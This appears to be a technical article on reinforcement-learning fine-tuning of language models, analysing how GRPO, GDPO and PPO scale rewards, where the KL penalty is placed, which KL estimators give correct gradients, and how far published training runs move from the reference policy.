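In a tool-use task, Liu, Dong and colleagues combined a correctness reward between −3 and 3 with a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a group. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 2.06, and correctness accounts for 94 per cent of its variance. Following the format adds 0.49 to an output's advantage. If all outputs in another group are equally correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and following the format adds 2. At β = 0.04 and with these deviations held fixed, training raises the log odds of good format by 12 for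 the first prompt and 50 for the second. How strongly training enforces the format on a prompt thus depends on how much the correctness reward varies within the group.

Summing the rewards also loses information. With two 0/1 rewards and two outputs, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the better output in the second case satisfies both criteria. Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore propose GDPO, which standardises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then standardises the sums over the whole batch. Before that last step, an output that scores higher on both criteria has twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one.

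They also claim that GDPO recovers a signal when three outputs have equal totals but earn them differently, with first rewards of 1, 1, 0 and second rewards of 0, 0, 1. The two standardised rewards are exact opposites here, so with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are still zero. The advantages would be nonzero only if the developer weighted the two rewards differently.

Standardising each reward separately, as GDPO does, also changes how much the rewards count relative to each other. When GRPO is applied to a plain sum, a point of format is always worth the same as a point of correctness within a group. Under GDPO, a point of each reward is worth 1 divided by that reward's spread in the group. If one output in a group of 16 breaks the format, the format reward has a spread of 0.24, so following the format is worth 4.1. If correctness has a spread of 2, a point of correctness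 is worth 0.5. Breaking the format then lowers an output's score as much as losing 8.3 points of correctness, more than the entire six-point scale. Each failure counts for more as failures become rarer, which may suit a safety rule but would be a strange way to treat a missing tag.

Developers can weight the standardised rewards, but Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training often still favoured the easier reward unless the weights were very different. Giving the easier reward only to outputs that scored well enough on the harder one worked better.

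In experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO applied to the summed rewards. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter model, and both models kept more answers short. In five runs on the tool-use task, GDPO reached higher scores for both correctness and format. GRPO without division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gain in correctness, but its format reward failed to converge.

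*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO with a KL penalty to train a model that searches for information. With this penalty, each reward has its own effective β on each prompt, equal to β multiplied by that reward's spread in the group and by the standard deviation used in the batch step. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), lists BNPO as another method for handling several rewards.

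Some rewards depend on the other outputs in the group, such as a bonus for being different from them. Subtracting the group mean weakens these rewards even before GRPO scales them. In a group of two, both outputs are equally different from each other and get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it entirely. Gao and colleagues calculate that GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's intended weight in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and always less than half.

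They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of human answers to opinion questions, using two samples per question and a reward that penalised repeating the other sample's answer. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error from the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected estimator, which credits each output with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. The main runs used neither a KL penalty nor division by the standard deviation, so the collapse came from the group mean alone.

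## Does it matter where the KL penalty is placed?

Moving the KL penalty can change the optimum even when the score and β stay the same. If the penalty is inside the reward, later scaling affects the score and the penalty equally, so the effective β is still β. If it is a separate loss term, scaling the scores changes the penalty's relative strength. GRPO's original penalty also has a different gradient, that of KL(π_ref‖π), so the bound exp(reward range / β) does not apply to it.

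### One score, three placements

PPO pipelines usually subtract β·log(π/π_ref) from the score before computing advantages, so whitening the advantages leaves the effective β unchanged.

A group-scaled method can also put the penalty in the reward. It computes r − β·log(π/π_ref) for each output, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the expected update is the gradient of the ordinary objective, E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), divided by that standard deviation. The best policy for a single prompt is therefore still the tilted optimum at β.

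GRPO standardises only the scores and subtracts the penalty in the loss, so with an exact penalty and large groups, the effective β is s·β, where s is the spread of the current policy's scores. The table applies all three placements to the running example at β = 1, where s settles at about 2.09.

| Placement of an exact penalty | Effective β | Odds multiplier of A over C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
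| In the reward, advantages scaled over the batch | β | 1,097 | 0.73 |
| In the reward, total scaled within the group | β | 1,097 | 0.73 |
| Separate loss term, scores scaled within the group | s·β | 28 | 0.14 |

The separate KL term restrains the policy more here only because the scores have a spread above 1. With a 0/1 checker, it would be at most half as strong as a KL penalty with the same β inside the reward.

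### Does group scaling misweight the penalty?

Yao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty should stay outside the group-scaled reward. They show that, for a 0/1 checker and a success rate p, GRPO's advantages follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). The derivative of this function is 1/√(p(1−p)), the factor by which GRPO multiplies the reward signal. They take the intended objective to be 2·arcsin(√p) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), in which the KL term is not multiplied by that factor.

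If the penalty is included in the reward before scaling, the scaling also multiplies the KL term by roughly 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the success rate. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 10 at 1 per cent and 32 at 0.1 per cent. Relative to the objective that Yao and colleagues assume, the penalty per unit of divergence is five times as large on a prompt solved 1 per cent of the time as on one solved half the time.

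Whether this is an error depends on the objective the developer wants. Scaling multiplies the reward and the KL penalty by the same factor, so β alone sets the balance between them within each prompt. A developer who wants a bound based on the reward range, with one known β for all prompts, would prefer this placement. But all prompts share one network, so the factor also affects which prompts influence the updates most.

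A more practical problem arises when all the outputs in a group have the same score, for example when all 16 answers are correct. GRPO normally gives them advantages of zero, but with the penalty in the reward, their rewards still differ through the log-ratios. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β and scales these differences up to the usual size, whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001. Close to the tilted optimum, the division mostly magnifies noise, as advantage whitening does in PPO.

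Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Every run that included the KL penalty in the group-scaled reward collapsed. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the distorted objective, but the cancellation of β could also explain it, and the runs do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Averaging the penalty over tokens

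If a pipeline subtracts β times the average of the token log-ratios from the output's score, instead of β times their sum, the penalty for an output of T tokens is T times weaker, which makes the effective β equal to β/T. At 500 tokens, β = 0.05 acts as 0.0001, and a one-point score difference multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead of e²⁰.

When outputs differ in length, no single effective β describes the result. Setting the derivative of the averaged objective to zero gives an amplification of

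exp(T·(r − λ)/β − 1),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. Suppose two outputs both score 0.001 above λ, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. At β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the longer output over the shorter by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, although their scores are equal. Below λ the effect reverses, and training suppresses long outputs more than short ones.

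GRPO's original loss also averages over tokens, but it averages the advantage term and the penalty together. Each token has the full advantage of its output, so dividing both sums by T, or by the number of tokens in the whole batch, leaves their ratio unchanged. The factor of T appears only if the score and the penalty are averaged differently, and a reader can't tell whether they are from a reported β.

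### What GRPO's penalty differentiates to

Computing KL(π‖π_ref) exactly would require a sum over all possible outputs, so pipelines estimate it from samples. Write u for π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). The simplest estimator, often called k1, is the log-ratio −log u. GRPO uses another, k3:

u − 1 − log u.

Both estimators average to KL(π‖π_ref) because u averages 1 over the policy's own outputs. The k3 estimator is never negative and generally varies less between samples.

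Training, however, uses the estimator's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate is accurate. Changing the policy affects KL(π‖π_ref) by changing both the log-ratio of each output and how often each output occurs. Automatic differentiation of a penalty on outputs already sampled captures only the change in log-ratios.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a k1 penalty in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy, because the gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's outputs. The gradient of k3 is (1 − u)·∇log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

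Tang and Munos call this restraint incidental because it comes entirely from the term u − 1, which is there to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any number c still gives a correct estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), but it makes the restraint c times as strong, and setting c = 0 removes it.

The table compares how strongly the two penalties push an output's probability down (positive values) or up (negative values), in multiples of β.

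| Output's probability relative to the reference | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times as high | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| 100 times as high | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 |

With k3 in the loss, the penalty's pull on an output that has become more likely than under the reference model never exceeds β, so making it even more likely meets almost no extra resistance. Making an output less likely than under the reference model meets much more resistance than it would with KL(π‖π_ref).

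### Vojnovic and Yun's stationary policies

In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the effect of this penalty when GRPO also standardises the scores. They treat each output as a single choice, ignore ratio clipping, and look for a stationary policy, one that further training would leave unchanged.

Let z be an output's standardised advantage, averaged over groups generated by the stationary policy itself. Raising the output's probability slightly increases the reward term at the rate z and the penalty at the rate β·(1 − π_ref/π). At a stationary policy, the difference

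z − β·(1 − π_ref/π)

must be the same for every output, or moving probability between outputs would improve the objective. Averaged over the policy's outputs, z is zero because the advantages in each group sum to zero, and 1 − π_ref/π is zero because u averages 1. The common value is therefore zero, which gives

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = 1/(1 − z/β).

When z is much smaller than β, the amplification is close to e^(z/β). At z/β = 0.1, both are about 1.11. But the amplification grows without limit as z approaches β. At z/β = 0.99, it is 100, whereas e^0.99 is only 2.7.

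At a stationary policy, every output's z must be below β. With β = 0.04, even the best output must score less than 0.04 standard deviations above the policy's average, which is possible only if that output has nearly all the probability.

For two answers and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation exactly. If the better answer has reference probability q, its final probability is

p = [1 + 2β²q + √(1 + 4β²q(1 − q))] / [2(1 + β²)].

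With q = 0.01 and β = 0.04, p is about 0.998. The odds of the better answer rise from 1:99 to about 638:1, a factor of roughly 6×10⁴. The size of the score difference doesn't appear in the formula, because GRPO's scaling cancels it.

The exponential bound does not hold for this procedure, because the formula implies that p is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any q above zero. At β = 0.04, a better answer with a reference probability of one in a billion would also end at 99.8 per cent, an amplification of about a billion. At β = 1, it would still end at about 50 per cent. In practice, training might never sample such an answer and so never approach this stationary policy, but the protection would come from limited sampling rather than the penalty.

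Smaller groups cap amplification, but only at a very large β. No advantage in a group of G outputs exceeds √(G−1) in size, so a cap exists when β is greater than √(G−1), which is 3.87 for groups of 16. At that group size, keeping amplification at or below 1,000 requires a β of about 3.88, and keeping it at or below 10 requires a β of 4.3.

The limit on suppression is much tighter. With groups of 16 and β = 0.04, an output that the stationary policy still produces can be at most 98 times rarer than under the reference policy. A developer who wants to keep a rare behaviour rare needs a limit on how much more common it can become.

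This analysis treats a whole output as one choice, while GRPO applies k3 to every token. Tang and Munos point out that the token-level gradient uses prefixes generated by π, whereas the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) for whole outputs would use prefixes from π_ref. The token-level gradient is therefore not the gradient of the KL divergence between whole outputs in either direction.

If all outputs have the same length, the same argument applies at each token. The token's amplification is 1/(1 − g/β), where g is how much choosing that token raises the expected advantage. For tokens that barely affect the outcome, this is close to the exponential form. But at β = 0.04, a token that largely decides whether the answer is correct can easily have a g above 0.04, and the policy must then keep shifting towards that token until g falls below that value.

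### Corrected estimators

Vojnovic and Yun correct the penalty by multiplying k3 by π/π_old, the ratio of the output's new probability to its probability when the group was sampled. The gradient then also accounts for how often each output occurs, which makes it the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence in the standard objective. The stationary policy is again exponential, proportional to π_ref·exp(z/β).

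The table compares the two penalties for two answers with fixed scores, where the better answer has a reference probability of 0.01. For the corrected penalty at β = 1 with very large groups, the table shows the first stationary point that training reaches when it starts from the reference policy.

| β | Group size | Original: final probability | Original: odds multiplier | Corrected: final probability | Corrected: odds multiplier |
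|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 11 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| 1 | Very large | 0.51 | 103 | 0.15 | 17 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.96 | 2,400 | Almost 1 | 7×10¹⁰ |
| 0.04 | Very large | 0.998 | 63,000 | 1 | Unlimited |

At β = 1, the corrected penalty restrains the better answer more than the original penalty does. At β = 0.04, it lets training remove the worse answer almost completely, which the original prevents. The correction makes the exponential theory apply, but it also allows a much larger odds multiplier at the small β values common in practice.

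Differentiating k2, which is half the squared log-ratio, also gives the correct gradient when applied to whole outputs. This holds even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. According to Yao and colleagues, the verl library has an option called k3+ that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

Applying k2 separately to each token still misses part of the gradient, because an early token also affects the penalties on later ones. To correct this, Tang and Munos weight each token's update by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the sequence. They omit earlier log-ratios because these contribute nothing on average.

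FRPO, a method from Yao and colleagues, adds the same sum to GRPO. It standardises the scores within each group, then subtracts β times the sum of the remaining log-ratios from each token's advantage. The penalty has the correct gradient but is not scaled with the scores, so the effective β is still s·β and varies between prompts.

The evidence for FRPO is mixed. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the 30-billion-parameter model trained with FRPO solved 45 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO with the penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with FRPO, solving 42 per cent compared with 51 per cent for GRPO. These figures are averages over resampled answers, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

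Clipping the log-ratio inside the penalty creates a different mismatch. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping it to between −τ and τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective in a way that more data cannot correct. Once an output's log-ratio exceeds τ, raising its probability further does not increase its penalty. The exponential bound therefore fails for outputs rare enough that their log-ratio can exceed τ.

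### Tests of the placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the KL estimators k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset at β values from 0.05 to 1. They used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Training |
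|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Wrong | Stable |

Putting the k3 estimator in the reward is harmful because it penalizes outputs that have become less likely than under the reference policy, as well as those that have become more likely. For a token that has become 100 times rarer, k3 is 94.4. At β = 0.05, sampling that token subtracts 4.7 points from the reward, nearly five times the reward for a correct answer, so training makes the token even rarer. With k1, sampling the same token would add 0.23 points.

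At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on university science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the improvements were 16 and 4 per cent respectively.

Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to the correct gradient. In a test at β = 0.1, adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, also did better than k3 in the loss. But the same β does not restrain the policy equally under each arrangement. Performance fell as β rose, and k3 in the loss kept KL(π_ref‖π) lower, so part of the gain could come from weaker restraint. Shah and colleagues say their measurements of divergence and entropy do not explain the difference.

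These results don't contradict the collapses that Yao and colleagues found with the penalty in the reward. RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and neither does Dr. GRPO, which Shah and colleagues used for training on outputs from older versions of the policy. Their evidence for putting k1 in the reward therefore doesn't extend to group-scaled methods.

### What models and libraries use

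InstructGPT put k1 in the reward, while DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1 put k3 in the loss. In early 2025, Vojnovic and Yun reported that TRL's default β for GRPO was 0.04, which they also used in their example. Tang and Munos later listed TRL and Open Instruct among the libraries that incorrect KL gradients might affect.

By December 2025, verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all let users put the k1 estimator in the reward, and Shah and colleagues list the settings for each. They also report that another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss term. Because one library can offer several arrangements, readers cannot work out the permitted odds multiplier from the library's name and β alone. A training report would also need to state the estimator, its placement, how the code averages over tokens, and whether it divides by the group's standard deviation.

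## How much of the permitted ratio do real runs reach?

Real runs usually stop far below the maximum permitted ratio, exp(reward range / β). In one badly over-optimised run, a typical output became about 10³⁷ times as likely as under the reference policy, while the maximum was about 10¹¹⁹. At the very small β common in training for reasoning, the number and size of the updates affect where a run ends much more than the KL penalty does.

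### What a measured KL means

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average logarithm of the amplification over the trained model's outputs. A measured KL of 10 nats therefore means that a typical output is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. Individual outputs can be far from this average. In the running example at β = 1, the KL is 2.9 nats, which corresponds to a typical factor of 17, but A is 73 times as likely as before, and B and C are less likely.

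To estimate the KL, a developer samples outputs from the trained model, computes each output's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this average is unbiased but noisy, and can be negative even though the true KL cannot. In the running example at β = 1, a set of three samples contains no A about 2 per cent of the time, which makes the estimate negative.

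GRPO's k3 estimator is never negative, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. Outputs that training has made very rare cause this. In the example at β = 0.5, the true KL is 4.58 nats. About 80 per cent of the time, a hundred samples will all be A. k3 then gives 3.61 nats, because almost a full nat of its expected value comes from B and C, which are missing from the samples. The simple log-ratio gives 4.60 nats on the same samples.

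Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled text and adding up the results. This estimator is also unbiased and never has higher variance than the simple average. It gave the most stable estimates when they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews.

None of these methods can rule out large changes in outputs that nobody sampled. If training raises an output's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁵, the output becomes 10¹⁵ times as likely but adds only about 0.0003 nats to the KL. There is about a 90% chance that it would not appear in ten thousand samples. Averaging over prompts can also hide changes, because a shift of 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.01 nats to the average.

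A known KL does limit how common a behaviour can become. If the reference policy shows the behaviour with probability p and the trained model with probability q, the KL is at least

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this expression as the minimum KL needed to raise a policy's success rate from p to q. If a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a billion, a KL of 10 nats allows a final probability of up to 52 per cent, and 1 nat allows up to 6 per cent. Guaranteeing that the behaviour stays below one in a million would require a KL under 0.000006 nats, which is far too small to verify by sampling.

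### Published values

The clearest published figures are now dated. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI set a target for the KL in 2019, and Huang and colleagues reported values for two of their 2024 summarisation runs with a one-billion-parameter model. The ceiling in the table uses the highest and lowest scores, 8.3 and −5.5, that their one-billion-parameter reward models gave on validation data.

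| Run | β | Scores before the penalty | KL in nats | Typical amplification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Adaptive, starting at 0.15 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 6 (target) | 400 | Changes with β |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024, first run | 0.05 | Offset adjusted only | About 50 | 5×10²¹ | 2×10¹¹⁹ |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024, second run | 0.05 | Offset adjusted only | About 85 | 8×10³⁶ | 2×10¹¹⁹ |

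On a logarithmic scale, the two runs reached 18 and 31 per cent of the ceiling. The ceiling is only a rough guide. The range for a single prompt may be smaller, because the validation scores come from many prompts with different offsets. It may also be larger, because outputs outside the validation data may have more extreme scores.

Even so, both had moved much too far. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 50 nats means each token was on average at least 2.6 times as likely as under the reference policy, and 85 nats means at least five times as likely. Some summaries ran their words together without spaces. A GPT judge preferred the two models' summaries to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time.

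Huang and colleagues point out that these runs nevertheless achieved a higher reward after the penalty. At β = 0.05, a KL of 85 nats subtracts only 4.25 points, and the scores had risen by enough to offset that. This is the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues described in 2023. It shows that a run can become useless long before it gets near the range bound.

Newer papers often plot the divergence instead of stating its value. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which changes how GRPO assigns credit to tokens, plots it for runs with models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The divergence was higher than under ordinary GRPO but stayed fairly stable during training. The paper attributes this stability to setting every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, which weakens the push away from bad outputs. Without such a limit, training can keep lowering the probability of a bad output, and the removed probability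 shifts to other outputs, whether or not they are good.

For a 0/1 checker, Dymetman shows that the KL at the tilted optimum is always below log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. This limit is a more useful comparison than the range bound. On a question that the reference policy solves 10 per cent of the time, the limit is 2.3 nats, however small β is. If the measured KL on that question is higher, training has done more than shift probability from wrong answers to correct ones. It may have changed the style or length of the answers, or concentrated on a few of the correct ones.

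When a paper reports only accuracy, the formula for raising a success rate still gives a minimum KL. In Mroueh's GSM8K run, average success rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent, which requires an average KL of at least 0.07 nats, though the actual value could be much higher.

### What stops a run before the optimum

The amount of training is the most obvious limit. Huang and colleagues generated a million summaries in batches of 512 and made four updates per batch, about 7,800 in total. They used AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Each update therefore usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, even if the scores are very large. The learning rate starts at 3×10⁻⁶ and falls linearly to zero, so a parameter can move by only about 0.012 over the whole run. Millions of these small changes can still add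 up to a large change in the output, so the limit on each parameter doesn't set a fixed limit on the KL.

A run can also reinforce only the behaviours it samples, and a million outputs are unlikely to include one that occurs once in a billion. Updates on other outputs could still make that behaviour more common, because all outputs depend on the same parameters.

Ratio clipping only loosely limits how far training can shift a model. With PPO's usual setting of 0.2, the objective gives no further gain for raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch. But if every token in a 53-token summary reached that limit, the whole summary would become 1.2⁵³, or about 16,000, times as likely within one batch. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so over the roughly 1,950 batches in Huang and colleagues' runs, the permitted factor for a single token would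 be e³⁵⁶.

Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce the band within a batch. All ratios are 1 at the first update, where clipping has no effect, so a large enough step can push them past the limit. If a pipeline makes only one update per batch, clipping never takes effect. Updates to other tokens can also keep changing the ratio of a token that is already outside the band.

Developers often stop a run early or publish an earlier checkpoint. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with a mixture of prompt templates, tested them at regular intervals and reported the best results. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best checkpoint came at step 720 when they averaged accuracy over questions. When they averaged it over benchmarks, the best checkpoint came at step 1,520, after about twice as much training.

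Early stopping can have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every output by exp(η·r), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After N updates, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(N·η·r), which is the tilted optimum for β = 1/(N·η). A hundred updates with η = 0.01 would give the running example's optimum at β = 1, and another hundred would give the optimum at β = 0.5. Actual gradient updates don't follow this path exactly, but the calculation shows why halving the number of updates can be similar to doubling β.

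### Controllers that target a KL

With an adaptive β like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, the target KL determines how far the policy moves, as long as the policy responds quickly enough to the controller's changes to β.

In the running example, a target of 2 nats leads to a β of about 1.17. A then has a probability of 56 per cent, and the odds multiplier of A over C is about 400. Because β adjusts to the scale of the scores, readers can learn little about such a run from a reported starting β, but the target and the final β are informative.

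The shape of the score distribution still matters because it determines which outputs account for the KL. With a target of 6 nats, a behaviour's probability on a prompt could rise from one in a billion to 32 per cent if that behaviour had the highest scores. The controller usually acts on the batch average, so the KL on individual prompts can be well above the target.

### Training without a penalty

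At β = 0, the range bound is infinite for any reward that varies. Lu and colleagues report that three well-known methods for training reasoning models, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, drop the KL term because it may limit reasoning performance. They also drop it in their own method, which they used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they trained GRPO models with β = 0.001, a value they say matches DeepSeek-R1's.

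*iGRPO* (2026), which trains a model with feedback from its own earlier attempts, tested values of β from 0 to 0.001. The best overall score was 70.23 per cent, at β = 0.0001, but the differences were small, and the paper used β = 0 because it makes training simpler. *AGPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning and for judging search advertisements at the Chinese retailer JD, found similarly small differences with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2 per cent at β = 0, 76.8 at 0.0005 and 76.3 at 0.001.

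These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a KL penalty is useful in general. With a 0/1 checker, even β = 0.001 permits an odds multiplier of e¹⁰⁰⁰, so all the tested settings leave the policy practically unconstrained. Neither paper's comparison includes a β large enough to noticeably change the optimum, such as 0.1 or 1.

Training without a penalty can also become unstable. *AGPO* reports that performance declined noticeably over hundreds of updates at β = 0. Lu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO and DAPO collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Their own method kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, but they warn that it may eventually collapse too. How much of the shift the published model retains therefore often depends on when the developers stop training.

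*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO with a penalty (β = 0.04) that pulled the policy towards the version that had generated the current batch. The models started from scratch and had no separate reference policy. This penalty restrains each step, as clipping does, but does not limit how far the policy can move over many batches. GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse, which seems to be evidence for restraining each step rather than for limiting the total distance.

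### Does unpenalised training stay close anyway?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They compared the resulting models with ones trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had moved less from the starting model and lost less of their ability on unrelated benchmarks.

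Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training data. GRPO learns from outputs that the current policy already produces, so it tends to find a good policy near the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given. In their language-model experiments, the divergence on the new task explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Their formula uses KL(π_ref‖π), which is sensitive to outputs of the reference model that training has made rare, so their values don't measure the average log-amplification of the trained model's outputs.

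*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a much less reassuring picture of training without a penalty. In this paper, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study a simplified policy with one adjustable parameter for each outcome. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its score minus the policy's average score, gradient ascent on the expected reward gives

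d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

The probabilities on the right-hand side give larger updates to outcomes that are already common, so when two correct answers have the same score, the ratio of the more common to the less common grows. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the policy inevitably collapses onto a small set of outcomes.

This collapse slows as there is less left to learn. If every outcome had the same score, all the a_i would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change. As the policy approaches perfect accuracy, the a_i of the correct answers approach zero, and the ratio between those answers' probabilities grows more slowly.

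Suppose a model starts with two correct answers at 30 and 10 per cent, and a wrong one at 60 per cent. Under this equation, the ratio between the correct answers rises from 3 to 8 when the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and to 24 at 99 per cent. A tilted policy would keep the ratio at 3. But at 99 per cent accuracy, the two policies are almost equally close to the starting model, with a KL from it of 1.02 nats under the equation and 0.86 for the tilted policy.

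The two papers' findings are therefore compatible, because a model trained without a penalty can stay close to the starting model in KL and still lose most of its variety among correct answers. A real language model shares its parameters between outputs, so the ratio may grow faster or slower than in the simplified policy.

### Strong optimisation that misses the tilted optimum

Dymetman tested KL-penalised training on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The model produces sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which gives 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are the same. The nine valid sequences get a reward of 1, and the other 18 get 0.

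As β approaches zero, the tilted optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. At β = 0.02 the two are nearly identical, because the odds multiplier is e⁵⁰. But the trained model has only 21 parameters, and its choice of the third token can depend only on the second, so it can't represent a policy that uses all nine valid sequences and always matches the last token to the first.

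Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of exact gradient ascent from eight random reference policies. At β = 0.02, on average 99.6 per cent of the trained model's outputs were valid, but its entropy, a measure of variety, was only 0.23. The restricted reference policy had an entropy of about 2.0 in the main example. The total variation distance between the trained and restricted reference policies, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70. The same small model could have reached a distance of about 0.36, though with fewer valid outputs.

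The objective favours this collapse. At β = 0.02, an extra percentage point of validity raises the objective as much as cutting KL by half a nat. A model that can't be both varied and accurate gains far more from accuracy than from variety, so it settles on sequences it can produce reliably, such as three identical tokens.

In the main example, about 35 per cent of the reference policy's outputs were valid, so the tilted optimum can make any sequence at most 2.9 times as likely. At β = 0.05, the trained model produced one sequence 99.3 per cent of the time, at least five times as often as the reference policy. That increase is more than the tilted optimum allows, but far below the range bound of e²⁰. The trained model's KL from the reference policy was at least 1.7 nats, while the tilted optimum's can't exceed 1.05.

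A large language model can use all the earlier text when it chooses a token, so it doesn't have this limitation. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checkers define targets that no standard token-by-token model can match, but it is unclear how often this matters in practice. The collapse also occurred with a less restricted model that could represent the target, which is more worrying for large models. Early in training, the strong push towards validity drove the policy to a few sequences before it could get near the optimum. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that lowering β gradually could help.

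Dymetman also suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β. To reach 90 per cent, β has to be 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A target success rate is easier to interpret than β, but choosing one doesn't ensure that training reaches the tilted optimum.

### What a paper has to report

Readers can compute the permitted amplification only if a paper specifies every step that affects the balance between the score and the penalty. To see how much of that amplification a run used, they also need a description of the training and the measured KL. The table applies these requirements to Huang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter PPO runs.

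| Quantity | Value in these runs |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Score and its scaling before the penalty | Learned reward model, shifted so that human-written summaries average 0 |
| Reward range for each prompt | Only the range across prompts, −5.5 to 8.3 |
| β | 0.05, fixed |
| Form and placement of the penalty | Token log-ratios, summed, in the reward |
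| Scaling after the penalty | Advantage whitening, with reward whitening as an option |
| Sampling | Up to 53 tokens, temperature 0.7 |
| Amount of training | One million summaries, four updates per batch of 512 |
| Optimiser and step limits | AdamW, learning rate 3×10⁻⁶ falling linearly, ratio clipping at 0.2 |
| Published checkpoint | End of training |
| Measured KL(π‖π_ref) | About 50 and 85 nats for two runs, curves for the others |

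With reward whitening off, the effective β is 0.05, so each point of score difference multiplies the odds by e²⁰ at the optimum. A reader can compute the odds multiplier for any two summaries of the same post by scoring them with the reward model, but the ceiling for that post remains unknown.

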